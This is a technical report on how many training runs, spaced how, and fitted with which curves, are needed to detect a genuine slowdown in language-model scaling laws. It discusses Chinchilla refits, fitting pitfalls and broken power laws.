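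Seven runs may be enough for the test but too few to conclude that the curve bends. If they are spaced one per decade of compute, only the largest lies past the break, and a single high point could just as well be an outlier or the start of a jump. Over the same range, 14 evenly spaced runs are needed to put three in the last decade, which is enough to fit both a jump and a bend with one point to spare.

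All of these numbers scale with σ². At 3.5% noise, the formula's 8 and 44 become about 90 and 540. At 0.2%, the level implied by Kim and colleagues' repeated runs, noise is no longer the main limit, and the number of runs depends on what it takes to check the shape of the curve.

### Repeat a scale, add a scale or extend the range

The number of runs is a poor measure of an experiment's compute, because large models take far more compute to train than small ones. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) points out that compute grows with the square of model size when parameters and data grow together. At that rate, one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 runs at 34 million or 65,536 runs at 4 million.

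Seven runs, one per decade of compute, have 56% power to detect a halving of the slope half a decade below the largest run, if σ is known to be 1%. The table gives the power after various additions to these runs, and the extra compute each addition needs as a multiple of the largest run's compute.

| Addition to the ladder | Extra compute | Power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 56% |
| Repeat the second-largest run | 0.1 | 63% |
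| Add a run at the break point | 0.3 | 65% |
| Repeat the largest run | 1 | 69% |
| Ten more copies of each of the six smaller runs | 1.1 | 79% |
| Ten more copies of each smaller run and one of the largest | 2.1 | 97% |
| Three more copies of the largest run | 3 | 78% |
| One run half a decade above the largest | 3.2 | 98% |

Repeating the largest run three more times improves the test only a little. The repeats give a precise value at the top of the curve, but the test compares that value with a prediction from the six smaller runs, and the noise in the prediction stays the same. Repeating the small runs reduces that noise and takes little compute. But even if the earlier line were known perfectly, a test using a single run half a decade of compute past the break would have only 82% power.

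The most effective single run to add is one that extends the range, and it is the only entry in the table that puts a second compute level past the break. It also takes the most compute. If the earlier line is well estimated, the gap between that line and a run D decades past the break is proportional to D, while the run takes 10^D times as much compute as one at the break. The precision gained per unit of compute is therefore proportional to D²/10^D, which is highest at D = 2/ln 10, or 0.87 decades, about 7.4 times the compute at the break. It falls to 77% of that maximum at half a decade and 39% at two decades. An experimenter with a particular break point in mind should therefore put the large runs between five and ten times above it, and use any further compute on repeat runs there before going higher. The exception is when the rival explanation is a curve approaching a floor, because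 the predictions of a break and a floor may not separate until much further out.

Concentrating the runs also reduces how many are needed. In the half-decade example, an even ladder needs about 30 runs when σ has to be estimated, while eight runs reach 82% power if one is at the bottom, four are at the break point and three are at the top. But the eight runs use 4.3 times the compute of the largest run, compared with about 2.7 times for the even ladder, because most of the ladder's runs are small. Three compute levels are also too few to show whether the curve was straight to begin with or whether the break was somewhere else.

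Laboratories increasingly let an algorithm choose the runs. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) says the usual practice is to train a dense grid of configurations fixed in advance. It proposes choosing each run by Bayesian optimisation instead, and using a statistical model to fill in the points that nobody has trained. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) stops unpromising runs early, so that compute goes to the models likely to lie on the best-loss frontier. Both aim to get the same curve with less compute. In a test for a bend, filled-in points should not count towards n, because they are predictions from the old curve. A rule that keeps the runs that look best will also keep some whose loss is low by chance, and if it prunes more aggressively at some sizes than at others, the selection alone could change the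 slope.

### The runs whose errors matter most

Lourie and colleagues also derive how an error in one run carries over to a prediction at a larger scale. The predicted log loss is a weighted sum of the measured ones, and for K runs the weight of run j is

h = 1/K + (x* − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σ(xₖ − x̄)²

where x* is the scale of the prediction and x̄ the average scale of the runs. Runs in the middle have little influence, and those at the two ends have the most.

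In the seven-run ladder above, the weights of the six smaller runs in the prediction for the seventh are −0.33, −0.13, 0.07, 0.27, 0.47 and 0.67, from smallest to largest. If the smallest model was badly tuned and its loss is 3% too high, the fitted line is too steep and the predicted loss for the seventh run is 1% too low. A large run that is on trend then looks 1% worse than predicted, which is a third of the gap that a real halving of the slope would produce half a decade of compute past the break.

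Small models are often badly tuned, according to the same paper. The experiments covered models from 4 million to 268 million parameters, with hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) drawn at random. The share of settings that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. No scaling law was visible with 4 settings tried at each size. It had not fully appeared with 16, was clear but imprecise with 64, and was accurate only with 256.

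This error doesn't average out like seed noise, because poor tuning can only raise the loss. It raises the loss most for the smallest models, so if every model size gets the same modest tuning effort, the curve will tend to start too high, fall too fast and then seem to flatten. That flattening can be mistaken for a real bend even though it comes from the tuning.

The remedy is to try more hyperparameter settings on small models, where each run takes little compute. Under the paper's model of random search, the expected gap to the best loss shrinks as M^(−2/γ), where M is the number of settings tried and γ is the effective number of hyperparameters. The gap is proportional to 1/M when γ = 2, and to 1/M² when γ = 1, the value that larger models approached. Combining this with the weights gives a formula for how many settings to try at each scale. It calls for a large search at the smallest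 size, a smaller one in the middle, where errors hardly matter, and as large a search as the budget allows at the largest size. Lourie and colleagues leave the full procedure, which is meant for predicting the loss of a larger model, for future work. For a bend, the same logic would apply to each run's weight in δ.

For their own comparison of two transformer designs, they argued that a few well-separated scales should be much more informative than many close together. They fitted the curve at 4 million and 34 million parameters and checked it at 134 million. This is a sensible way to compare two straight lines but a poor way to look for a bend, because the only evidence of a bend would be a missed prediction at the largest scale.

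Even an accurate ladder of runs gives unreliable predictions far above its largest model. Lourie and colleagues drew separate samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes from 4 million to 34 million parameters and fitted a law to each sample. The laws agreed near the data, but their estimates of the irreducible loss varied greatly, and so did their predictions at large scale. A much larger model may therefore miss such a prediction only because the irreducible loss was estimated wrongly.

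### What existing ladders achieve

Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) present the widest survey of how well ladders predict in practice in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*. They collected training losses from 485 models in more than 40 families, held out the largest size in each family, and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws to different subsets of the remaining models. They scored each law by its average percentage error on the held-out model.

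The best error they typically obtained was 4%, which they consider about as good as one can expect or need. They found no widely adopted modelling change that had been justified by a difference of less than 4%, and published reports put the variation between restarts of the same architecture at up to 3.5%. That 3.5% is a maximum and much higher than the seed noise in most of the experiments described earlier, so a carefully run ladder should do better. Some errors were lower. For example, checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, combined with parameters borrowed from other families, predicted the 7-billion model to within 1%. But for OPT, the same approach missed the 175-billion model by 37% when it started from 8.7 billion parameters and by 15% when it started from 30 billion.

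An error of 4% is small enough to choose between many training recipes, and Choshen and colleagues say that even 20% can be useful for that, but 4% makes a bend hard to detect. If the errors are normally distributed, an average miss of 4% corresponds to a σ of about 5%. If the curve's slope then halved from 0.05, the curve would have to continue for 2.4 decades of compute past the break before one new run had an 80% chance of revealing the change.

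"A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation" advises that five models are "a safe bet" and that more make the result more robust. These models can be small. In the GPT-3, Gopher and OPT families, the four smallest were enough to predict the largest to within 10%. Models closer in size to the target generally helped, but only weakly and inconsistently, because one model with an unusual result could distort the fit. In the Pythia family, adding the 2.8-billion-parameter model made the predictions worse, and cross-validation on the smaller models did not reveal the problem.

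One way to deal with seed noise is to train every size several times. Richman (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models*, used five seeds for models that predict motor insurance claims and averaged their predictions. Choshen and colleagues call repeated training wasteful and recommend more sizes instead, since a run at a new size also samples seed noise and adds information about the curve. Their argument is at least as strong when looking for a bend, because extra sizes show whether the curve is straight on either side of it. Some repeats are still useful for estimating σ independently of the curve.

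They also found that laws fitted to intermediate checkpoints predicted much better than laws fitted only to final losses, provided that the earliest part of training was left out. Dropping the first 10 billion tokens cut the error for some models, including OPT and Pythia, from over 15% to between 4% and 10%. But checkpoints from the same model are not independent, so fifty of them from five models still count as about n = 5 in the power formula.

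The guide doesn't specify whether to space the sizes evenly, logarithmically or in some other way. The calculations above give the spacing for a bend at a known place. If the bend could be anywhere, even spacing in log compute is a reasonable default because it doesn't favor any one position.

### Frontier models

Outsiders can't choose the number or spacing of runs and have to work with whatever models companies release. Suppose eight frontier models are spaced evenly between 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a range of 1.4 decades, and scatter around the trend by 1% of the loss. If the break is in the middle, the minimum detectable bend is 0.098 in natural-log loss per decade, or 85% of a log-log slope of 0.05. The test would miss a halved slope about six times in ten, and a slope that had fallen by three-quarters about three times in ten. Calculated exactly, the minimum detectable bend is 77%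 of the slope if the size of the scatter is known, and about 97% if the analyst has to estimate it from the same eight models.

A scatter of 1% is also optimistic for models with different recipes. If the scatter is 3.5%, the minimum detectable bend is about three times the original slope, so the test would usually miss even a complete stop in progress. For eight models to reveal a bend reliably, loss would have to start rising with compute almost twice as fast as it had been falling.

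Detecting a halving of the slope over the same 1.4 decades of compute would take 23 models at 1% scatter and about 280 at 3.5%. Detection is easiest when the analyst already knows the earlier line exactly and has only to compare one new model with it. If the slope halves and the new model is half a decade of compute past the break, that model will be 2.9% above the old line. The chance of a significant result is then 82% at 1% scatter and 13% at 3.5%.

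There is less usable data than the number of large models suggests. Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models, with entries up to mid-2025, that it believes took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Another 22 might belong on the list, but the evidence is inconclusive. Eight of the 33 have no compute estimate. Epoch AI rates the estimates for the other 25 as high-precision for nine models, low-precision for fourteen and speculative for two.

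Those nine high-precision estimates are unevenly spread. Eight lie between 1.0 × 10²⁵ and 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (one of them, for Llama 4 Behemoth, was preliminary because the model was still in training), and the ninth is Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶. A test for a bend at 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore depend entirely on Grok-3, the only point above that level. Even if the scatter were known in advance to be 1% and comparable loss measurements were available for all nine models, the smallest bend this set could reveal would be about 80% of the slope.

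The eight models without an estimate include o1, o3, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the newest on the list. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* explains that its charts show only models with an estimate, and that coverage depends on what companies and researchers make public. Leaving these models out lowers n, but the larger loss is in q, because most of the missing points would have been near the top of the range or past the break.

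Filling the gaps with rough compute estimates introduces error along the horizontal axis. Epoch AI estimated the compute of several models from their benchmark scores, using curves fitted to models of known compute. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴.

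On a curve with a slope of 0.05, a 2.2-fold error in compute has the same effect as a 3.9% error in the loss. That is larger than the 2.9% gap that halving the slope produces over half a decade of compute. Errors in compute that are unrelated to its true value also flatten the fitted line, because they spread the points out sideways. For eight models spaced evenly over 1.4 decades, errors of this size would reduce the fitted slope to roughly half its true value. If compute is poorly known only for the newest models, only the top of the curve would flatten, which would look just like a slowdown.

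Compute estimates derived from benchmark scores have the opposite fault when an analyst plots them against benchmark scores. The method assumes that the model lies on the old curve, so it tends to put the model there whether or not the true curve has bent. Epoch AI rightly presents these estimates as fairly speculative and useful for judging how large a model is, but they can't serve as evidence about the shape of the curve they were read from. Epoch AI did not use the method for reasoning models such as o1, because their scores may relate to training compute differently.

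Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data with estimated compute above 10²⁶ FLOP, and a projection of past trends put the number of such models at around 30 by the start of 2027. Thirty models would be much better than two or three, provided that their developers disclosed the compute. But with 3.5% scatter, they would have to span 4.3 decades of compute to reveal a mid-range halving with 80% power, and frontier models span less than half of that.

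### Why a developer can see what outsiders cannot

A developer with a ladder has the advantage in every term of the formula. It knows the compute of each run, can cover six decades of compute instead of 1.4, and can put runs on both sides of a suspected break. Most importantly, its σ is the noise between runs of one recipe, which may be 0.2% of the loss. Reflection AI ignores differences of less than 5% in compute efficiency, which suggests noise on a similar scale, since a 5% difference corresponds to about 0.24% of the loss on a curve with a slope of 0.05.

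With 0.2% noise, the developer's plain seven-run ladder can detect a bend of 13% of the slope when its largest run uses about three times the compute at the break. With the eight frontier models and 1% noise, the bend had to be 85% of the slope to be detectable. If the slope halved, outsiders would probably miss it, but the developer's largest run would be about 14 standard deviations above the old line.

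Large developers could also repeat runs at sizes that used to be the frontier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that a lab with computing power equal to a million Nvidia H100 chips could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. Its median estimates put OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each above the equivalent of a million H100s at the end of 2025, although much of that capacity serves customers. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the bottom of the range that outsiders have to work with.

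This advantage shrinks towards the largest compute budgets, where there is usually only one run. If that run missed the predicted value by 3%, the developer would know that something had changed, but not whether it was the slope, the recipe or a mistake in the run. The developer's findings also apply only to its own recipe, so a company could be right that its curve is straight even if a competitor's has bent.

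## Choosing the curve that a bend is measured against

The power calculations above assumed that an unbroken scaling curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes. If that assumption is wrong, more runs will only make a false bend look more certain.

### How an irreducible loss bends the line

Take a law with an irreducible loss, or floor, of 1.7:

L = 1.7 + (C/10²¹)^(−0.15)

The exponent is 0.15 at every scale, but it applies only to the reducible loss, the part above 1.7. On log-log axes the slope of the total loss is

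slope = 0.15 × (L − 1.7)/L

Between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁴ FLOP, the reducible share of the loss falls from 62% to 17%. The slope falls from 0.094 to 0.026, a factor of 3.6, although the law is the same throughout.

Suppose an analyst has seven runs from this law, one per decade from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁴ FLOP, and fits two straight lines that meet at 10²¹. The exponent appears to halve, from 0.076 to 0.038. The two lines pass within about 2% of every run, and with 1% noise the change of slope would be nearly 12 standard errors from zero. A single straight line is no better, because when extended to 10²⁵ FLOP it predicts a loss of 1.69, which is lower than any model could reach under this law.

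The usual remedy is to subtract the floor and plot only the reducible loss, which gives a straight line with a slope of 0.15. But no model has reached the floor, so analysts have to estimate it from the same runs. The table shows what happens if the estimate is wrong by 0.05 in either direction.

| Compute (FLOP) | Loss | Slope of the loss | Slope after subtracting 1.65 | Slope after subtracting 1.75 |
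|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 4.52 | 0.094 | 0.147 | 0.153 |
| 10²⁰ | 3.11 | 0.068 | 0.145 | 0.156 |
| 10²² | 2.41 | 0.044 | 0.140 | 0.161 |
| 10²⁴ | 2.05 | 0.026 | 0.131 | 0.175 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.88 | 0.014 | 0.117 | 0.209 |

If the estimated floor is too low, scaling appears to slow down, and if it is too high, scaling appears to speed up. An error of 0.05 in the floor is hard to see in the small models, where it is only 2% of the reducible loss. At 10²⁶ FLOP it is 28%, so the false bend appears near the top of the range, where people look for a real one.

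An error of 0.05 is ordinary. The floor estimated from the seven runs above would have a standard error of about 0.055 with 1% noise and about 0.011 with 0.2% noise.

### The Chinchilla replication

The best-known estimate of a floor for language models comes from the work behind Chinchilla, a model that DeepMind trained in 2022. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models to find out how best to divide compute between model size and data. One of their three methods was to fit the formula

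L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the irreducible loss.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce that fit. They reconstructed the data for 245 runs from a figure in the original paper, reading each run's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. The colour scale limited the accuracy of the losses to about 0.01. They excluded five runs with very little data for their model size, whose losses were up to 70% higher than those of models with similar compute, and fitted the remaining 240.

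| Parameter | Published fit | Replication | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

Rounding was one of two reasons the published law fitted the reconstructed runs poorly. The paper printed β as 0.28, while a comment in its source file gave 0.2849. For a model trained on 10¹¹ tokens, the rounding raises the data term by 13% and the predicted loss by about 0.04. That is roughly 2% of the loss, or ten times the seed noise in a careful scaling ladder.

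The other reason was that the optimiser, the program that searches for the best-fitting parameters, stopped before it found the best fit. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers too small for the optimiser to keep going. One of the lead authors later confirmed this. Even without the rounding, the published parameters fitted the data significantly worse than the new ones.

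The early stopping also explains why the paper's confidence intervals are so narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues computed them by bootstrapping, which means refitting the law to many random resamples of the runs. Each time, the optimiser stopped close to its starting values, so the refits barely differed. For β/(α + β), the exponent that describes how fast the best model size grows with compute, they reported an interval from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a standard error of 0.018, which makes an 80% interval about 50 times as wide. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so matching the published width would take 2,500 times the 240 runs that Besiroglu and colleagues used. That is 600,000 runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

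The two fits imply different optimal ratios of training tokens to model parameters. The published fit gives about 70, although Chinchilla itself used 20. The replication gives about 20, which agrees with the other two Chinchilla methods, but at 10²⁶ FLOP it is compatible with any ratio from 4 to 40.

The choice between the published law (without rounding) and the replication also affects what counts as a bend. At 20 tokens per parameter, their predicted losses differ by at most 0.4% between 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ FLOP. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the published law predicts a loss of 1.80 and the replication 1.88, which is 4.6% higher. A model exactly on the replicated curve would therefore look like evidence of a slowdown to anyone using the published one. If the slope halved, it would take about 0.8 orders of magnitude more compute to produce a gap of that size.

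### Nearly equal fits with different forecasts

An optimiser that runs to the end still returns only one set of parameters, and others may fit almost as well. In the seven-run example, a floor of 1.6 with an exponent of 0.137 matches every loss to within about 1.1%, because a lower floor and a smaller exponent nearly cancel over the range of the data. With 1% noise, nobody could tell this law from the true one.

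*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) measured how far such fits can diverge. On a synthetic ladder, it found two laws whose fitting errors were both within 1% of the lowest possible. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, their estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 74.6. The paper then applied the standard Chinchilla procedure to four real ladders, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data and the runs behind Meta's Llama 3, and searched for other laws that fitted at least as well. On these ladders, the estimates differed by factors of 14 to 146.

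These large factors reflect much smaller differences in loss. Where the slope is 0.026, a 5% difference in loss corresponds to a nearly sevenfold difference in compute. Part of the spread comes from poor optimisation, since the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the minimum. The ranges are not confidence intervals, because Mlodozeniec and Frei did not model the noise in the runs. Still, an analyst who compares a new model with a single fitted curve ignores an uncertainty that could easily be larger than the bend.

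The search's starting point can also affect the result. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) refitted the reconstructed Chinchilla data from various starting points. A search that started from the published parameters ended close to them, even though a search from 4,500 starting points found a law with a lower fitting error. Readers often can't check for this, because only 28 of the 51 scaling papers surveyed in *(Mis)Fitting* described how they fitted their curves, and only 19 provided analysis code.

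Another Chinchilla method groups runs with equal compute, fits a parabola to each group's losses against model size, and takes the lowest point as the best size. But the true curve is not a parabola. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this mismatch can systematically bias the estimate, for instance when the sizes in a group are not centred on the best one. If the centring gets better or worse as compute grows, the bias could bend the curve of best size against compute.

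### Kaplan against Chinchilla

Two competent groups can get different exponents for the same quantity. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent near 0.5. For a thousandfold increase in compute, the best model grows about 155 times larger under the first exponent and about 32 times larger under the second.

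Hoffmann and colleagues pointed to differences in training, such as the learning-rate schedule and the use of larger models. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, Porian and colleagues later reproduced both results by changing the learning rate's warm-up and decay, which parameters they counted, and the other training settings.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, focused on how parameters are counted. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into lists of numbers and make up most of a tiny model but very little of a large one. If the Chinchilla law holds for the full count, then on Kaplan's count the best model size grows with compute with an exponent of β/(α/3 + β) for very small models and β/(α + β) for very large ones. With the replication's values, these are 0.76 and 0.51. Pearce and Song also used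 the Chinchilla law to simulate 20 models, ranging from 790 non-embedding parameters to 1.58 billion, and fitted a power law to the results. The exponent was close to Kaplan's 0.73. Kaplan's exponent can therefore be a local slope of Chinchilla's curve, and the difference between the two exponents doesn't require a change in how models learn.

The same thing happens whenever the horizontal axis is off by a constant. If every parameter count includes an extra c, the measured exponent for a model whose true size is N is α(1 + c/N) instead of α. An extra 40 million parameters nearly doubles the exponent for the smallest model in the Chinchilla data, which has 42 million, but barely changes it for the largest, which has about 16 billion, so the curve starts steep and then flattens. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) refitted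 the Chinchilla data with constants between roughly −40 million and +40 million, and the fitted α ranged from 0.199 to 0.481.

Other errors in the count do less harm. Multiplying every count by the same factor only shifts the curve sideways. Chinchilla's practical advice, to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, is also more robust than the exponents behind it. Schaeffer and colleagues found three possible readings of the original parameter counts, which differed by up to 15.2%, and all three gave a best ratio close to 20.

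The two groups' laws for the loss also differ in shape, since Kaplan's has no floor. At 20 tokens per parameter, the replicated Chinchilla law has a slope of 0.086 at 10¹⁸ FLOP, 0.051 at 10²⁰ and 0.027 at 10²². The slope at 10²⁰ is almost the same as Kaplan's 0.050, partly by luck, since the two groups used different data. If losses followed the replicated Chinchilla law up to 10²² FLOP, an analyst who compared them with an extension of Kaplan's straight line would conclude that the slope had nearly halved, while one who compared them with the Chinchilla law would find no bend.

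### When size and data interact

Chinchilla's formula adds a term for model size to a term for data, so it assumes that more data improves the loss equally at every size. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on two large grids of runs and found that growing size and data together helped more than the formula allows. They added one exponent, k, to link the two:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

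With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. On their own grid of runs up to about 10²¹ FLOP, the Chinchilla formula explained 99.2% of the variance in held-out losses within the range. But it missed three runs at about 10²² FLOP by 5.2% on average, while the new formula missed them by 0.7%. A slope that halved at 10²¹ FLOP would produce a miss of about 6%, so the error from a slightly wrong formula can look like a large bend, even when the formula fits very well within the range. On the other grid, the new formula reduced the average error on the most distant runs only from 2.5% to 2.3%. The extra exponent is worth including in a test, but it hasn't replaced the older formula.

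These formulas matter most when the ratio of tokens to parameters changes along the curve. If a laboratory trains its small models on 20 tokens per parameter and its largest on 100, the analyst has to correct for the difference before looking for a bend. Runs that all use the same ratio provide little information for this correction, because model size and data rise together and the analyst can't separate their effects on the loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) shows that such a design leaves the parameters of the fitted law poorly determined.

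### Vertical axes

The choice of vertical axis can create or remove a bend. In this invented example, a benchmark score rises with each tenfold increase in compute. If p is the share of correct answers, the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)).

| Compute | Accuracy | Error rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 10% | 90% | −2.2 |
| 10× | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 100× | 90% | 10% | 2.2 |
| 1,000× | 98.8% | 1.2% | 4.4 |

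Accuracy rises by 40 points, then 40, then 9, which looks like a sharp slowdown. For the same results, the error rate falls by factors of 1.8, 5 and 8.2, which looks like a speed-up on a logarithmic axis, and the log-odds rise in a straight line. None of these axes is right in every case. Accuracy has to flatten near 100%, so a slowdown there is little evidence of anything but the test's maximum score. Log-odds remove that limit only if the benchmark's answer key has no errors and scale affects performance on all the questions in a similar way.

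Some metrics also hide gradual progress. Accuracy, for example, gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which abilities that seemed to appear suddenly at large scale improved smoothly when the researchers counted wrong tokens instead of measuring accuracy.

A capability index has a choice of curve built in. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for instance, combines many benchmarks into one score per model and assumes that the score on each benchmark follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve as capability rises. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well but stretch part of the scale. The models would keep the same ranking, but the slope of the trend could change.

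### Weights, exclusions and tuning

Even with a fixed axis and formula, the curve depends on how the fit weights the runs. If the noise is a constant percentage of the loss, ordinary least squares on the logarithm of the loss treats the runs equally. In the example with a floor of 1.7, fitting the raw loss instead gives a 1% error at 10¹⁸ FLOP almost five times the weight of a 1% error at 10²⁴, so the curve fits the small models closely and can miss the large ones. Fitting an unweighted line to the logarithm of the reducible loss has the opposite problem. The error variance is 13 times as large at 10²⁴ as at 10¹⁸, so the line depends too much on the noisiest run.

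The Chinchilla procedure uses the Huber loss, which squares small errors but penalizes larger ones only in proportion to their size. This protects the fit from outliers. But if only one run lies beyond a break point, its influence on the fit will be limited too, so the analyst has to check the residuals as well as the parameters.

Researchers often leave out their smallest models, which may not follow the same law, but this also hides curvature. In the example, a straight line through the six smaller runs predicts a loss of 1.82 at 10²⁴ FLOP, and the actual loss of 2.05 is 13% higher. Fitting the line without the three smallest runs shrinks the gap to 3.8%. When Li and colleagues instead dropped their largest models and kept only those with up to about 100 million parameters, the predicted best ratio of tokens to parameters changed substantially.

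Tuning can even change the direction of a curve. When Kim and colleagues used the customary weight decay, a setting that discourages overfitting, the loss stopped improving as the models grew, and the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million. When they tuned the weight decay separately for each size, arriving at values 8 to 32 times the customary 0.1, the loss fell steadily. Without the second experiment, the reversal would have looked like a limit of scale. These models had far too little data for their size, so ordinary training runs may be less sensitive to weight decay.

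A close fit does not show that the runs were well tuned. Li and colleagues compared a ladder whose learning rate they tuned at every scale with others that each used one rate throughout. The law with the lowest fitting error came from one of the fixed-rate ladders. That ladder used the rate that worked best for the billion-parameter models, even though the 12-million-parameter models did best with a rate four times as high.

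### A procedure

An analyst can guard against most of these mistakes by trying to explain the data without a bend first:

1. Before looking at the largest runs, choose the axes, the way of counting parameters and compute, the weights, and a rule for excluding runs.
2. Fit several smooth curves to the runs below the suspected break point. These should include a straight line on log-log axes and a power law with an estimated floor. If the ratio of tokens to parameters varies, add formulas in size and data, with and without the extra exponent k.
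3. Start each fit from many points and check that the optimiser has converged. Keep every set of parameters that the measured noise can't rule out, not only the best one.
4. Discard any curve whose residuals are too large for the noise or follow a clear pattern.
5. Predict the largest runs from each remaining curve, with a range that covers both the noise in those runs and the uncertainty in the curve.
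6. Claim a bend only if the largest runs fall outside the range, on the same side, for every remaining curve. Then check that the result survives other reasonable choices in the first step.

In the seven-run example with 1% noise, the largest run lies almost nine standard errors above the straight line fitted to the other six. But that line also misses the six runs by up to 5%, too low at both ends and too high in the middle, so step 4 rules it out. The power law with a floor predicts the largest run correctly, with a standard error of 1.7% including that run's own noise, so the analyst has no bend to report.

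The procedure makes real bends harder to detect. For 80% power in this example, the largest run would have to miss the prediction by 3.8% if the analyst could safely assume a straight line, but by 4.9% if the analyst also had to estimate a floor. Some real bends will also look like a floor, as in the invented ladder at the start of the report. With 2% noise, the procedure would not rule out either explanation of that ladder, so the analyst could not claim either a bend or an unbroken curve.

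## Fitting a broken power law

The procedure above can show that no smooth curve explains the largest runs, but it doesn't give the position or size of the bend. That takes a formula with the bend built in. The best-known one is the broken neural scaling law, which Caballero and colleagues adapted from astrophysics, where similar formulas describe the energy spectrum of cosmic rays:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ᵢ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ·fᵢ)

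Here y is the loss or another measure of error, x is compute or whatever else the experimenter scales up, and the product has one factor for each break.

| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | Floor that y approaches as x grows |
| b | Offset, which moves the part above the floor up or down |
| c₀ | Slope before the first break |
| dᵢ | Position of break i |
| cᵢ | Change of slope at break i (negative if the curve flattens) |
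| fᵢ | Sharpness of break i (smaller values are sharper) |

With one break, the slope of the part above the floor is

slope = c₀ + c₁·u/(1 + u), where u = (x/d₁)^(1/f₁)

If a slope of 0.05 halves, c₁ is −0.025. At the break point u equals 1, so half of the change in slope has taken place. About 80% of the change falls within 1.9·f₁ decades around that point, which is about a fifth of a decade if f₁ is 0.1 and nearly two decades if f₁ is 1.

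The law has three parameters plus three for each break, so it has six with one break and nine with two. A ladder of seven runs therefore has only one more run than a one-break law has parameters, and too few runs to fit two breaks. For the nine frontier models with precise compute estimates, a two-break law would have as many parameters as points. Caballero and colleagues fitted some of GPT-3's benchmark results using only seven model sizes and predicted the eighth, but they chose tasks with low seed noise. They say many other tasks would need considerably more than seven points.

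### Steps of a fit

Caballero and colleagues begin with a grid search. They try many combinations of parameter values, keep the one with the smallest squared error on a logarithmic scale, and refine it with an optimiser. With ten values per parameter, the grid has a million combinations for one break and a billion for two.

The starting values matter because the error has many local minima. A sharp break can settle in the gap between any two runs, and the optimiser often can't move it to a better gap without passing through worse fits. If the break point ends up far beyond the largest run, its parameters barely affect the error, so the optimiser tends to leave it there. In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), Caballero, Jaini and colleagues extended the formula to several inputs at once, such as model size and data. They started each fit from 20 random points and kept the result with the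 lowest error. *RoboJEPA* (2026), a study of models that predict the results of a robot's actions, also used several restarts and added a small penalty on large parameter values.

The scale used to measure error also affects the fit. The 2022 paper fits log(y + 1) instead of log y for numerical stability. If error rates fall from 50% to 5%, this gives a 1% relative miss at 50% 49 times the weight of the same relative miss at 5%, where the largest models are.

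To choose the number of breaks, Caballero and colleagues set aside the largest few of the runs available for fitting. They fit the law with zero, one, two or more breaks to the rest and keep the version that best predicts those largest runs. If a sharp early break makes the smallest runs useless for forecasting, they sometimes drop those too and choose the cut-off in the same way.

These choices can greatly change the result. For *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) obtained the developers' code, but it didn't specify how to choose the number of breaks or the cut-off. They tried four versions, which differed in how many runs they set aside and whether they dropped small ones. On 16 curves with double descent, where the error falls, rises and falls again, the four versions' average prediction errors ranged from 3.8% to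 9.9%.

Holding out the largest runs is also a poor way to test for a bend near the top of the range. Suppose only the largest of seven runs lies past the break. If the analyst holds it out, the other six all lie on the old line, and a one-break law has enough parameters to fit their noise exactly. The comparison shows which version forecasts better from the small runs, but those runs contain almost no information about the bend. To test for the bend, the analyst needs runs past the break in both the fitted and held-out sets.

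Another approach is to fit each formula to all the runs and penalise extra parameters. *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* (2026) compares four formulas this way, using a score called AICc. For the models it studies, a broken power law scored best when the dataset grew, and a power law with a floor scored best when the model grew.

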